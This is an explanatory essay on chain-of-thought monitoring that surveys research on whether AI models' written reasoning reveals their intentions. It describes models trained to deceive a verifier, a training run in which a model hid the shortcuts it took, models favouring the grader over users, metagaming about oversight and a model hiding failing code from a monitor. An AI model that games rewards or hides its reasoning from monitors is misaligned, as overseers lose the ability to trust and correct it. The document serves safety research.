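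Korbak and colleagues caution that a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little planning. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it does not need to, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that the text can leave out what influenced the answer. Monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour on such tasks, but Korbak and colleagues warn that finding nothing suspicious is not strong evidence of safety.

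New designs could weaken the limit. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the sequential thinking typical of reasoning models. The more a model can work out internally, the fewer tasks require it to write down a plan. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought. Without these tests, developers could not base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on reading the model's chain of thought.

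Software agents may also know a lot about who is watching, whereas researchers had to give the robots in earlier experiments a model of the observer. A summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people are overseeing or scoring it, not just about the task. Metagaming became more common during training, in games as well as in tests of safety and ability. A model has to metagame to evade a monitor deliberately, though metagaming is not harmful in itself. It may not always show in the written reasoning.

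The reply about shared goals applies to software as well as robots, if training has given the agent the goals its developers want. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it has, since later versions increasingly favored the grader over users.

### Helpful and misleading solution-writers

An OpenAI experiment with language models closely parallels a planner that can either inform or mislead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The solution-writer's prompt assigned it one of two roles. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.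 In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the writer against it.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, they became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the misleading ones, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. As the dual-use argument predicts, training against one verifier made the same writer better at both explaining and deceiving.

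The verifier also became harder to fool, but only because the researchers knew the correct answers and could correct its mistakes. A verifier as large as the writer did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, which fits the point that a deceiver needs an accurate model of its observer.

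In another version, the writer earned reward for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. People's accuracy did not change significantly, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot. Rewarding a model for convincing an observer is therefore not enough to make it readable to people.

Solutions can also become unreadable when the reward does not favour deception. When Kirchner and colleagues trained the writer only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The helpful writer remained readable but solved only about 60 per cent of problems, compared with 80 per cent for the writer trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

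Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by having one model solve each problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. On a similar set of problems, the solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time, the pair 56.9 per cent, and a single model trained with roughly the earlier method 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

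The method makes an answer easier to check without revealing how the solver reached it. That may be enough for a maths problem, because if a reader can verify every step of a proof, it does not matter whether the author wanted to mislead them. Readable intentions matter more when people cannot check the result this way, but in those cases researchers also lack the correct answers that the training depends on.

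### Training pressure on written reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues worried that training the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a later training run at Google that shows how this can happen. The run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

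According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features typical of shortcut solutions became 26 per cent more common during the run. The model had therefore not stopped taking shortcuts, even though it mentioned them less. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the run was small and was not part of any production model.

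*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) introduces an automated rating of how readable and complete a model's reasoning is. It advises developers not to train models to score well on the rating, because a high score would then no longer show that the reasoning was useful to a monitor. The rating also covers only a model's default behaviour, so it does not account for a model that writes differently when it has something to hide.

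A model's reasoning may be uninformative even when the reward does not depend on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) gave pairs of models the same instructions and trained them with rewards that did not depend on their reasoning. One model in each pair was rewarded for following the instructions and the other for doing something else. For example, the second model might be told to keep to a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it, or told to write working code but rewarded only if the code failed some of the tests.

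On average, the models with the wrong reward broke the instructions 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of these cases. The reasoning was mostly about how to follow the instructions, even when the answer then broke them. Writing too many words takes no planning, so at least in that task the model did not need to use its chain of thought as working memory. The result may not apply to harmful behaviour that takes many steps.

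Developers can recover some of the lost information. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from examples what was being rewarded, then added its description to the instructions during training. The trained models began to discuss the reward openly, and scores for how much a monitor could learn from their reasoning rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This method makes the bad behaviour easier to see but does not remove it.

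Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a different method, rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. A model could earn this reward, like the similar one Strouse and colleagues used, through a private code that only an informed observer can read. Anwar and colleagues therefore also penalise the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from giving familiar words new meanings.

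The method was tested on a model that had learned to hide failing code from a monitor. A monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the model's cheating before the extra training and 37.4 per cent afterwards, so it still missed most of the cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent.

### When readability is evidence

While an agent is still acting, an observer's confidence in its apparent intentions should not exceed their confidence that it is not deceiving them. Readable intentions are therefore evidence of safety only if the observer has some other reason to believe they are real. Three conditions would provide such a reason.

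**If the agent gains nothing from what the observer believes**, it has no reason to prefer a false belief to a true one. Researchers have tested this only in part. Kirchner and colleagues varied what the solution-writer gained from convincing the verifier, and people's accuracy moved in opposite directions for the writer's two roles, but one of those results is from the flawed pilot. The condition is also hard to meet when safety is at stake. If people will stop an agent whose goal they dislike, the agent benefits when they believe it has a different goal. A robot fetching a cup for a colleague meets the condition much more easily.

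**Someone checks the readings against outcomes.** This has had more testing, mostly on short tasks with known answers. Such checks made the people in study 7 and the maths verifier harder to fool. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) builds the check into training. A model gets a prompt containing something that might sway its answer. One judge sees only the answer and decides whether it went the way the influence pointed. Another sees only the reasoning and decides whether the model openly said it was following the influence. The model gets 4 points if both say yes, loses 2 if only one does and gets nothing if neither does. It therefore loses points if it announces one intention and acts on another. It also gets more points for openly giving in to the influence than for resisting it, so the training could make it easier to sway.

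Checks can also show how common deception is. If people check 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no deception, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. This works only if the agent behaves the same way on the tasks nobody checks. Baum argues that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary work can learn to obey the rules only during the training. Outcome checks are also untested on goals that take months to show or that never show.

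**The observer's method is not a training target.** In the Google run, which tested this directly, the reasoning became less revealing when the penalty applied to it. Yan and Hewitt's experiment shows that meeting this condition is not enough, because a badly chosen reward for the answer can also make the reasoning uninformative. The condition is also hard to meet completely. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may still, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose reasoning the monitor does not flag. They suggest that developers measure monitorability during training and consider going back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls.
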